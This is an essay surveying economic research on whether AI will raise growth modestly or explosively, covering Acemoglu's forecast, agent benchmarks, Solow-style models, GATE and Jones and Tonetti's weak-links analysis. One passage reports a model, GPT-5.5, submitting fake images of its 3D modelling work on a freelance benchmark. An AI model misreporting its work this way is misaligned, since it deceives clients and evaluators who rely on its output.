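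New goods and tasks are a bigger omission. Earlier technologies created new kinds of work, such as programming and airline piloting, and a formula that adds up savings on existing tasks can't include any of it. Acemoglu says that the gains from new tasks could in principle exceed those savings. He defends leaving the new tasks out by saying in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "I don't think we know those yet". That is a fair reason not to estimate them, but it means that 0.66 percent is a forecast of only one effect of AI. He also warns that some new tasks will be harmful, such as manipulating people or attacking computer systems. These can add to GDP while making people worse off.

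Leaving out AI's effect on research probably matters less, at least within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, but note that better research could raise growth permanently, whereas cheaper services raise it only for a time. They mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which suggests new materials, though somebody still has to make each material and test it. Korinek and colleagues do model AI's effect on research. In their extreme scenario, research input is about 32 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. The extra research would eventually raise the stock of useful ideas by 10 percent, but raises it by only 0.6 percent by 2030. They consider their result a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways better AI could speed up AI development. Acemoglu's omission is reasonable for assistants that help people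 write faster, but it would be hard to justify for AI that could run a laboratory.

Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. This hardly matters for a gain of 0.66 percent. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the formula gives a gain of 3.2 percent, while the exact answer is 2.9 percent. The gap is much wider for large changes. Suppose AI made half of the economy's tasks ten times cheaper. With savings measured in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, the formula implies that TFP is multiplied by √10, or about 3.2. The exact multiple is about 2.3 if tasks are complements with σ = 0.5, and about 5.5 if they are substitutes with σ = 2.

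If tasks are complements, as Acemoglu believes, the approximation slightly overstates the gain, so it doesn't explain why his forecast is low.

### Did capabilities stay the same?

Acemoglu's productivity forecast covers the ten years to 2034, so nobody can check it yet. But researchers can already test his assumption that the tasks AI can do and the savings it brings will stay much as they were in 2023.

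The most relevant evidence comes from paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The researchers gave the same briefs and files to AI agents, systems that can carry out many steps on their own, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

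Scores have since risen quickly. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced an update in which the highest score was 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other recent models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Some of the improvement comes from changes to the test set-up rather than better models. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that for the summer update the testers added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. They also let the leading model, Claude Fable 5, spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the others. The set-up can't explain all of the improvement, though, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also had the inspecting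 agent and scored only 6.3 and 8.3 percent.

AI has made similar progress on puzzles. ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which the solver works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. When economists met for their workshops in September 2025, it was still a standard example of a task that was easy for people but that AI couldn't do. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent on the second version that May, according to Chollet and colleagues, who designed it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, also verified Astra's scores on the newer third version, which were perfect with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard set-up.

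Solving puzzles has no obvious economic value, so this result mainly shows that a list of things AI can't do goes out of date quickly. The freelance projects are directly relevant to Acemoglu's inputs. His 27 percent saving came from people using a chatbot or an assistant for short pieces of work. When an agent completes an 11-hour project that the client accepts, it saves nearly all of the labour, because people only have to write the brief and check the result. Some of these projects were in fields like animation and 3D modelling, so the list of exposed tasks has probably grown too.

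### Does better AI mean profitable automation?

Acemoglu could accept all of this and still forecast a small effect, because his formula uses the share of work where AI is profitable, and a model that can do a job only some of the time may not be worth its cost.

A rough calculation from the freelance test shows why. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If an agent spends $150 on every attempt and succeeds 15.8 percent of the time, each success costs about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3 percent and the same budget, a success would cost about $360. Automation would have gone from unprofitable to profitable within a few months. (An agent needn't spend its whole budget, and Claude Fable 5.2 may have had a different one, so the exact figures don't mean much.)

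The $360 excludes the cost of finding out which projects succeeded. Clients would have to check the work themselves, because AI isn't yet good at it. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the model's shape. If an expert has to spend two hours checking each attempt, much of the saving disappears.

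Ordinary office work is harder to automate than a test with clear instructions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. The paper suggests three reasons why AI's economic effects are smaller than benchmark scores would imply: many benchmarks compare AI with earlier AI instead of with people, most include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. The point about grading also supports Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, since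 AI may be improving fastest at work where success is easy to measure.

Even profitable technology can spread slowly. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft and kept that layout after electricity arrived. The large gains came about thirty years after the invention, once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor into an assembly line. Firms may need to reorganise just as thoroughly before they can hand whole projects to AI, although software is easier to install than motors.

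These are good reasons to keep the profitable share low, but they don't justify leaving Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can now affect half of all work and saves half of the labour when firms use it. With his 23 percent for profitability, the formula gives 0.50 × 0.23 × 0.50 × 0.535, or about 3.1 percent over ten years. That is nearly five times his forecast, though still only 0.3 percentage points a year. With these inputs, the result would fall back to 0.66 percent only if firms found AI worth using for just 5 percent of the work it could affect.

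## What would have to be true for growth to explode?

Acemoglu's formula adds up the savings from one wave of technology, so growth returns to normal once firms have adopted that technology. Explosive growth needs a process that repeats, and growth theorists have two candidates: machines that build more machines without needing more workers, and AI that does the research that improves AI and other technology.

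Economists usually call growth explosive when it reaches 10 to 30 percent a year or keeps accelerating. At 30 percent, the strictest common threshold, the world economy would double every two to three years, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out.

### Why growth is slow now

The economist Robert Solow published the standard textbook model of growth in 1956. Output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

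Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is capital's weight in production, which economists often set at one third. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because there aren't enough people to work with the extra machines. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. But twice as many machines still need twice as many replacements as they wear out. As an economy builds up capital, replacement takes a growing share of its investment, until nothing is left for expansion.

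Sims (2026), in *AI in the Solow Model*, a lecture for undergraduates at Notre Dame, tries treating AI as a single permanent rise in productivity, from 1 to 1.25. Capital's weight in production is one third, people invest 20 percent of output, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Output jumps 25 percent at once. The extra output allows more investment, which raises output again, but only by 0.8 percent the next year and by less each year after that. The economy ends up about 40 percent richer and then stops growing unless technology keeps improving.

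### When machines can do all the work

The result is different if capital can do labour's tasks. A new machine then doesn't need a worker, so the thousandth machine adds as much as the first, and output becomes proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

A is now the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

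g = s × A − d

Growth at this rate can continue indefinitely with no new workers or inventions. Whether the rate is high depends on the numbers.

| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital | Capital worn out each year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/3 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 1 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The top row uses roughly today's ratio of output to capital. If machines took over all work but stayed that expensive relative to what they produced, the economy would grow more slowly than it does now. Explosive growth therefore requires cheap machines as well as capable ones. At 15 percent growth, each machine produces output worth its own cost in a year.

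The machines also have to last. Computer hardware that goes out of date in five years loses roughly 20 percent of its value annually. If half of all capital lost value that fast and the other half lost 5 percent a year, growth would drop from 15 to 7.5 percent. If all capital lost value that fast, growth would stop unless people invested more.

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A rises too, growth accelerates. If A starts at 1 and rises 10 percent a year, with the other numbers as in the 15 percent case, growth rises from 15 percent to 17 percent after one year and 19.2 percent after two. People could prevent this by consuming more of their income and investing less. But the return on saving rises along with A, so even impatient people have a reason to keep investing. Trammell and Korinek show that saving could fall fast enough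 to stop the acceleration only if extra consumption lost its value very quickly as people got richer.

Land is a more serious limit, because machines can't build more of it. Suppose land has a weight of 5 percent in production and machines can do everything else. Doubling the machines then raises output by 93 percent, so returns diminish again, though slowly. In the long run, growth equals TFP growth divided by land's weight. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, output would grow 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital's weight is one third.

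That long run could be very far off, however. If machines started out as expensive as today's capital, with 20 percent of output invested and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, growth would start below 3 percent a year and take about a century to reach 10 percent. Explosive growth in the 2030s would require machines to become much cheaper first.

AI might meet that requirement, since software can do some jobs without a robot. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers what would happen if an AI worker needed about as much computation as a human brain, and computation cost what it does today. People would spend much of their extra income on more digital workers, and the effective workforce of the richest economies would grow at double-digit rates. Nobody knows yet how much computation an AI would need to fully replace a worker.

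### When AI does the research

Automated research could make machines cheaper much sooner. Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

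Ideas do seem to get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes a finding that American research effort must double every 13 years, or grow by more than 5 percent a year, to keep growth steady. If TFP grows by about 1 percent a year, the formula implies that β is roughly five times λ. Each doubling of technology would then multiply the research effort needed to keep growth steady by about 30.

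Human research effort can't increase that much for long, because the population grows too slowly. AI research effort might. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the simplest case, in which a fixed set of chips runs AI researchers as good as human ones. Let A measure how efficiently the AI uses those chips. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, so R rises in step with A and the formula becomes

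growth of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23 percent. If β is instead 1.1, each doubling lowers it by 19 percent.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter of the 2019 NBER volume, consider feedback through the whole economy. Better technology raises output, output pays for more capital, and the capital does more research. In the Solow model, doubling A eventually multiplies the capital stock by 2^(1/(1−α)), which is about 2.8 when α is one third. If capital does all the research, growth explodes when

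λ ÷ (1−α) > β

With the rough American figures, this condition is far from being met. Research gets 30 times harder while the capital available to do it rises less than threefold, so automating research would raise growth only temporarily. The condition becomes easier to meet as machines take over ordinary production too, because that raises α, and it would be met if α rose above 0.8.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that much less automation is enough. Its model has several research sectors instead of one, and progress in each makes research in the others more productive. Growth explodes if this technological feedback and the economic feedback from higher output together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

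Their result depends heavily on computer hardware, where returns to research have diminished much more slowly than in other sectors. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their plain-language account in World Commerce Review, they calculate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for growth to accelerate eventually, though that could take a long time. But in a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

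A singularity here is a date at which the equations give infinite output. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and argues that it is harder to approach than such models suggest. Each round of improvement involves designing, training and testing the next system, which takes time. Progress can accelerate enormously even if each round takes the same time, but a singularity requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero.

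Even a lasting acceleration in software is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and finds that progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves in two ways at once. It must do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also get more done per chip, or the fixed supply of computing power will be spread too thinly. Each kind of improvement needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what it yields. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide ranges, and progress accelerates in 49 percent of simulations. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which could lower those odds.

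Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50 percent. It gives 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for greater chip production alone. The software gains would probably come first and the chip production gains last, since programmers can change software in a day and a chip factory takes years to build.

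### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, the source of the largest forecast in Cunningham's compendium, puts investment, AI research and automation into one model. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) divides it into three modules:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The automation module turns effective compute into work. Compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute used for running the trained systems determines how many digital workers are available to do them.
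- The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and other capital to produce output, some of which goes back into AI.

Users of Epoch AI's model can change the amount of compute that full automation requires, the difficulty of substituting one task for another and the cost of expanding quickly. *AI and explosive growth redux*, also from Epoch AI, reports that under the default settings growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The timing also depends on the settings. In one run with the defaults, which the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss in Justified Posteriors' *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, the world economy grew by 23 percent in 2027.

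Even partial automation can raise output a lot. If AI takes over 30 percent of tasks and the displaced workers move to the other 70 percent, each remaining task gets 1/0.7, or 1.43 times as much labour. With enough capital to match, output can rise by 43 percent. That is about 20 percent a year if it happens over two years, but less than 2 percent a year over twenty. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent, and so does how easily people change jobs. GATE has settings for two cases, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks and one in which they never work again.

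GATE also assumes unusually good investment decisions. A benevolent planner chooses how much to invest and, in the basic version, knows exactly how AI will develop. Such a planner would put enormous sums into chips well before they paid off, while real investors have to worry that the chips won't pay off. Users can turn on one add-on that makes the planner uncertain about AI, which should slow investment, and another that makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spread to others.

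The paper lists other simplifications. GATE ignores the supply of training data and productivity growth from sources other than AI. It uses a fixed list of tasks and a simple account of what consumers want, and it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. This last simplification could matter a great deal, because extra computing power may help much less with plumbing than with paperwork.

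### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) show that a standard Solow model with automation can produce a growth explosion from innocuous-looking numbers. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five assumptions would all have to hold. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast.

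AI would have to automate work quickly and throughout the economy. By the same arithmetic as for GATE, lifting growth from 2 to 10 percent for a decade would require automating a little more than half of all work. Firms are far from that. Nick Bloom and co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives (summarised in Princeton 2026) and found that about 70 percent of firms use AI, but executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. It has had little effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expect it to double productivity growth over the next three, which would still leave growth far below 10 percent.

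Those who expect fast growth can answer that a survey of people using assistants is weak evidence about systems that do whole jobs. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, also points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. This shows that firms and cities can be rebuilt that fast. But those countries were copying factories and methods that already worked elsewhere, while firms adopting advanced AI will have to discover how to use it.

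People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas say spending could shift instead to messy jobs that resist automation, goods whose value depends on a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes reviewers who raised a similar objection to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. One argued that if productivity doubles every year for one product and stays flat for another, overall productivity growth eventually falls towards zero. There is a familiar precedent in farming, where machines do most of the work that once occupied most of humanity. Because people can eat only so much, food now takes a small share of spending in rich countries.

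Growth could explode if the unautomated part of the economy keeps shrinking. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI automates tasks fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Human services may survive even full automation. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services, and observe that people still spend money on horses and sailboats. How much this slows growth depends on the share of income people want to spend on human services.

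Trammell and Korinek also describe an intermediate case in which machines build other machines without human help, but people still have to help make consumer goods. If the stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year and capital's weight in consumer goods is one third, consumption grows by 5 percent a year. That is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, but the result relies on a convenient production function in which labour's share of consumer spending never changes.

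The optimists have a good argument that physical inputs need not limit growth in the long run. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 percent of the economy and note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth. Over ten years, though, the number of finished power stations and chip factories limits growth.

Somebody also has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Books by Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford raise an old worry that an economy without workers would have no customers. Imas discusses this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and concludes that AI would make the economy shrink only under extreme assumptions. The income workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend or invest it. Machine-driven growth depends on them investing it, and Trammell and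 Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages. In other models, the result is gloomier because retirees hold most of the capital and want to spend it soon.

Investment hasn't been lacking so far. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how large a boom would justify AI firms' spending. The five largest cloud computing companies made capital investments of about $380 billion in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The paper estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19 percent of American private fixed investment. This spending is good evidence of what the companies expect, but weaker evidence of what will happen, since firms have overbuilt before. It also doesn't show whether people with falling wages will buy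 what the investment produces.

AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value either. In the machine economy, such damage acts like extra wear and tear. If attacks destroyed 5 percent of all capital every year, growth would fall from 15 to 10 percent. Those who expect fast growth can reply that losing that much capital every year would be extraordinary, and that defenders will have AI too. Fear of attacks might do more harm than the attacks themselves if hospitals, banks and power companies refused to connect AI to their systems, which would slow automation where it could help most.

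Moll and Imas's remaining assumption is that automated research makes technology grow explosively. Benjamin Jones (2025), who co-wrote the chapter with Aghion, writes that how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold back progress. An AI that designs a cancer drug in an afternoon doesn't shorten a trial in which doctors follow patients for five years. Software has fewer such delays, so models of explosive research start there.

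Explosive growth doesn't strictly require explosive technology, because once machines are cheap and can do all the work, the economy can grow by 15 percent a year with no further inventions. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly accelerate growth, whereas automating research alone might not. For the next 15 years, however, Moll and Imas are probably right to include explosive technology as a condition. Raising output per unit of capital from one third to one in that time would require gains of 7.6 percent a year, which is hard to imagine without very fast research.

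### Moll's bet

Moll has staked $40,000 on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the bet, which he and four others made on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill put up $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $25,000 each, on official US real GDP per person rising by at least 15 percent within a year, by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho joined Moll with $200,000 to bet against them.

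*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) also measures the 15 percent from the highest GDP per person reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then recovered to 104, it would have grown by nearly 16 percent but would be only 4 percent above the old peak. The population includes only humans, even if statisticians someday count AI systems.

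At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. If Moll and Imas's five assumptions were independent, each would need to be about 72 percent likely for all five to have a 20 percent chance of holding. They probably aren't independent, because a system that could automate research would probably also help firms automate everything else. The odds are also an imperfect measure of anyone's beliefs. Money is worth less to people who have become much richer, so somebody who expects an explosion has less reason to bet on it. That objection is weaker in MacAskill's case because his winnings would go to charity.

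The bet's threshold is also higher than the essay's. If growth reached 12 percent a year, Moll and Imas's prediction would be wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. The same would be true of an AI transformation that did not show up in official GDP.

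## How much can unautomated tasks hold growth back?

Growth can explode once machines do all the work, but people will probably keep doing some of it for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate how much the remaining human tasks would slow growth in the meantime. They find that if AI simply continues the automation of the past 70 years, American growth rises from about 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075.

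Growth stays slow because of weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly. In the classic example, the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold, and better engines wouldn't have saved it. Jones (2026) makes a similar point about computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop machine has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

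### What free tasks are worth

Jones and Tonetti combine the quantities of all tasks (Y₁, Y₂ and so on) into total output (Y) with a standard formula. Leaving out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, it is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

This is easier to follow with σ = 0.5 and only two tasks, because it then becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

Suppose the economy does 2 units of each task. The right-hand side is ½ + ½, so output is 1. If machines raise the first task tenfold, to 20 units, output rises to 1.82. A thousandfold increase raises output to 1.998. Output can't exceed 2 however much of the first task machines do, because the second task's term keeps the right-hand side above ½. If σ were 2, output would be (√Y₁ + √Y₂)², which grows without limit as either task does.

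The same reasoning gives a general formula. In a competitive economy, each task's term makes up the same fraction of the sum as the task does of total spending. Suppose machines make a group of tasks free, and those tasks account for a share s of spending. Their terms fall to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the old sum. Output is the sum raised to the power −σ/(1−σ), so if the quantities of all other tasks stay fixed, output rises by the factor

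(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. The table gives the factor for larger shares and other values of σ.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
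| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The largest gains come last. In the σ = 0.5 column, making the first half of the economy free doubles output. Making the next 40 percent free raises output to 10 times its original level, and making the 9 percent after that free raises it to 100 times.

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's two-thirds of GDP, which corresponds to the 33 percent row. With their σ of 0.3, an infinite supply of cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

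That result depends heavily on holding the other quantities fixed, which assumes that the displaced office workers do nothing useful afterwards. In the two-task example, if everyone who did the first task moved to the second and did it equally well, the economy would have 4 units of the second task and output would quadruple instead of doubling. Few accountants would make good electricians at first, so output would probably rise by somewhere between the two. The software example, for its part, covers only what software does today. AI may take over work that software has never done, which would make s larger.

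### Seventy years of automation

The formula describes a single jump. Jones and Tonetti examined official US productivity data to see how quickly machines have taken over weak links. The data cover the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

They start from an odd result, which is that automating a task adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens. A firm switches when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. TFP growth is then

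improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × machines' lead

where the machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people do at theirs.

National statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, such as engine assembly or windscreen installation in car making. Each task had to exist in 1950 and be something a person could do. The tool then estimated how far each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

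The accounting also needs an assumption about which tasks are automated next. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as those people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to be good at work people find hard, like complicated arithmetic, and bad at work people find easy, like walking across a cluttered room. If so, machines take over the tasks that people do slowly and at high cost.

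Labour's productivity, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises this figure by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, it adds about 2.4 points (1.7/0.7), which leaves −0.1 points for improvement in people and everything else. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

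People have hardly improved in these statistics, which already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become ever cheaper while doing the same third of the work, so their share of income would have fallen from about a third to nearly nothing, and further improvements would have hardly mattered. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. For car making, retail and software, where the scenario stops new automation in 1987 instead, 50 to 57 percent of TFP growth is lost. For computers the loss is only 20 percent, because so much of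 that industry's growth came from other sources.

The reliability of the 87 percent figure depends mostly on how accurately Deep Research estimated automation. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57 percent, which is still most of the growth. But if the true automation rate was half what the tool reported, the machines' minimum lead drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the evidence no longer gives much support to automation as the main source of growth. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times. That would show whether the tool gives consistent answers, but those answers could still be wrong about how much of the work machines did in 1957.

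### Two simulations of the future

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti extend the model so that the economy spends part of its output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Workers and machines can move between tasks, unlike in the table above.

In one simulation, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950, while in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

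| | AI continues the past | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | explodes, but not for at least 75 years | infinite income shortly before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | eventually falls to a low rate | eventually falls to a low rate |

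In the simulation based on the past, incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. Incomes follow almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks stay human permanently, and diverge only after that. If some tasks stay human, growth is eventually limited by how fast people improve at them. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection.

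The faster simulation's starting growth rate of 4.2 percent is a problem because it is about twice what the United States has had. The simulation is best read as showing what would happen if the whole economy behaved like its most dynamic industry. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years.

In the case where the human share shrinks towards zero but never gets there, Jones and Tonetti derive a condition for an explosion. It depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

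(improvement in people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

If Φ is above 1, each round of new ideas leads to a larger one and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles down. With output growing 3 percent a year, Φ is about 1 for private business (0.95 in the exact calculation) and about 2 for computers. The business figure is so close to 1 that small changes determine whether growth eventually explodes. With σ at 0.5, the same formula gives 1.3. Even with a higher Φ, the explosion can be far off, as in the computer simulation, where the wait is 40 years.

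The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that the machines' lead was 5 points or more and that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all later TFP growth. The figures above come from the March draft. By May, in a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed slightly faster growth in the simulation based on the past. In the simulation based on computers, the highest labelled figure had risen from 9.6 to 13 percent.

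Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, because improving one link in a chain does little good but breaking one can do enormous harm. Someone could use a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory without waiting for robots. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, is more reassuring. It suggests that slow growth may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk, though this applies only to the dangers that come with fast growth.

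### How good is the evidence for σ?

Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate of how easily one task substitutes for another. They infer it from studies of a related quantity, how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole:

- Gechert and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many earlier studies and argue for a mean of 0.3.
- Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on American manufacturing plants and estimate 0.5 to 0.7.
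- Young (2025) used data on American industries and finds about 0.4 to 0.5.

These published estimates should be higher than σ, which describes only substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform, and they also automate some tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both effects.

The studies put an upper limit on the elasticity of substitution but leave a wide range below it, and Jones and Tonetti have moved their baseline through much of that range. It was 0.5 in the slides they presented in January, 0.3 in the March draft and 0.2 by the summer, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique by the blogger Peter McCluskey. In the one-off exercise of making half the economy free, those values give gains of 100, 35 and 19 percent. Jones published the 19 percent figure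 in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* for AI replacing all cognitive labour, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the journal's managing editor. A reader who sees only that figure would not know that the value the economists used six months earlier implies a doubling of GDP.

The simulations are less sensitive. In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, incomes in 2060 were 19 percent above trend, compared with 13 percent in the March draft. Forecasts for the next few decades are probably close because each draft fits the rest of the model to the same history.

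Spending on computers provides separate evidence that σ is below 1. Computing's share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3 percent, although computers are everywhere. If computing were a good substitute for other things, its share should have risen sharply as it became cheaper. Instead, it has behaved as one would expect of a complement. This evidence is more persuasive than the capital and labour studies because it concerns the technology most like AI.

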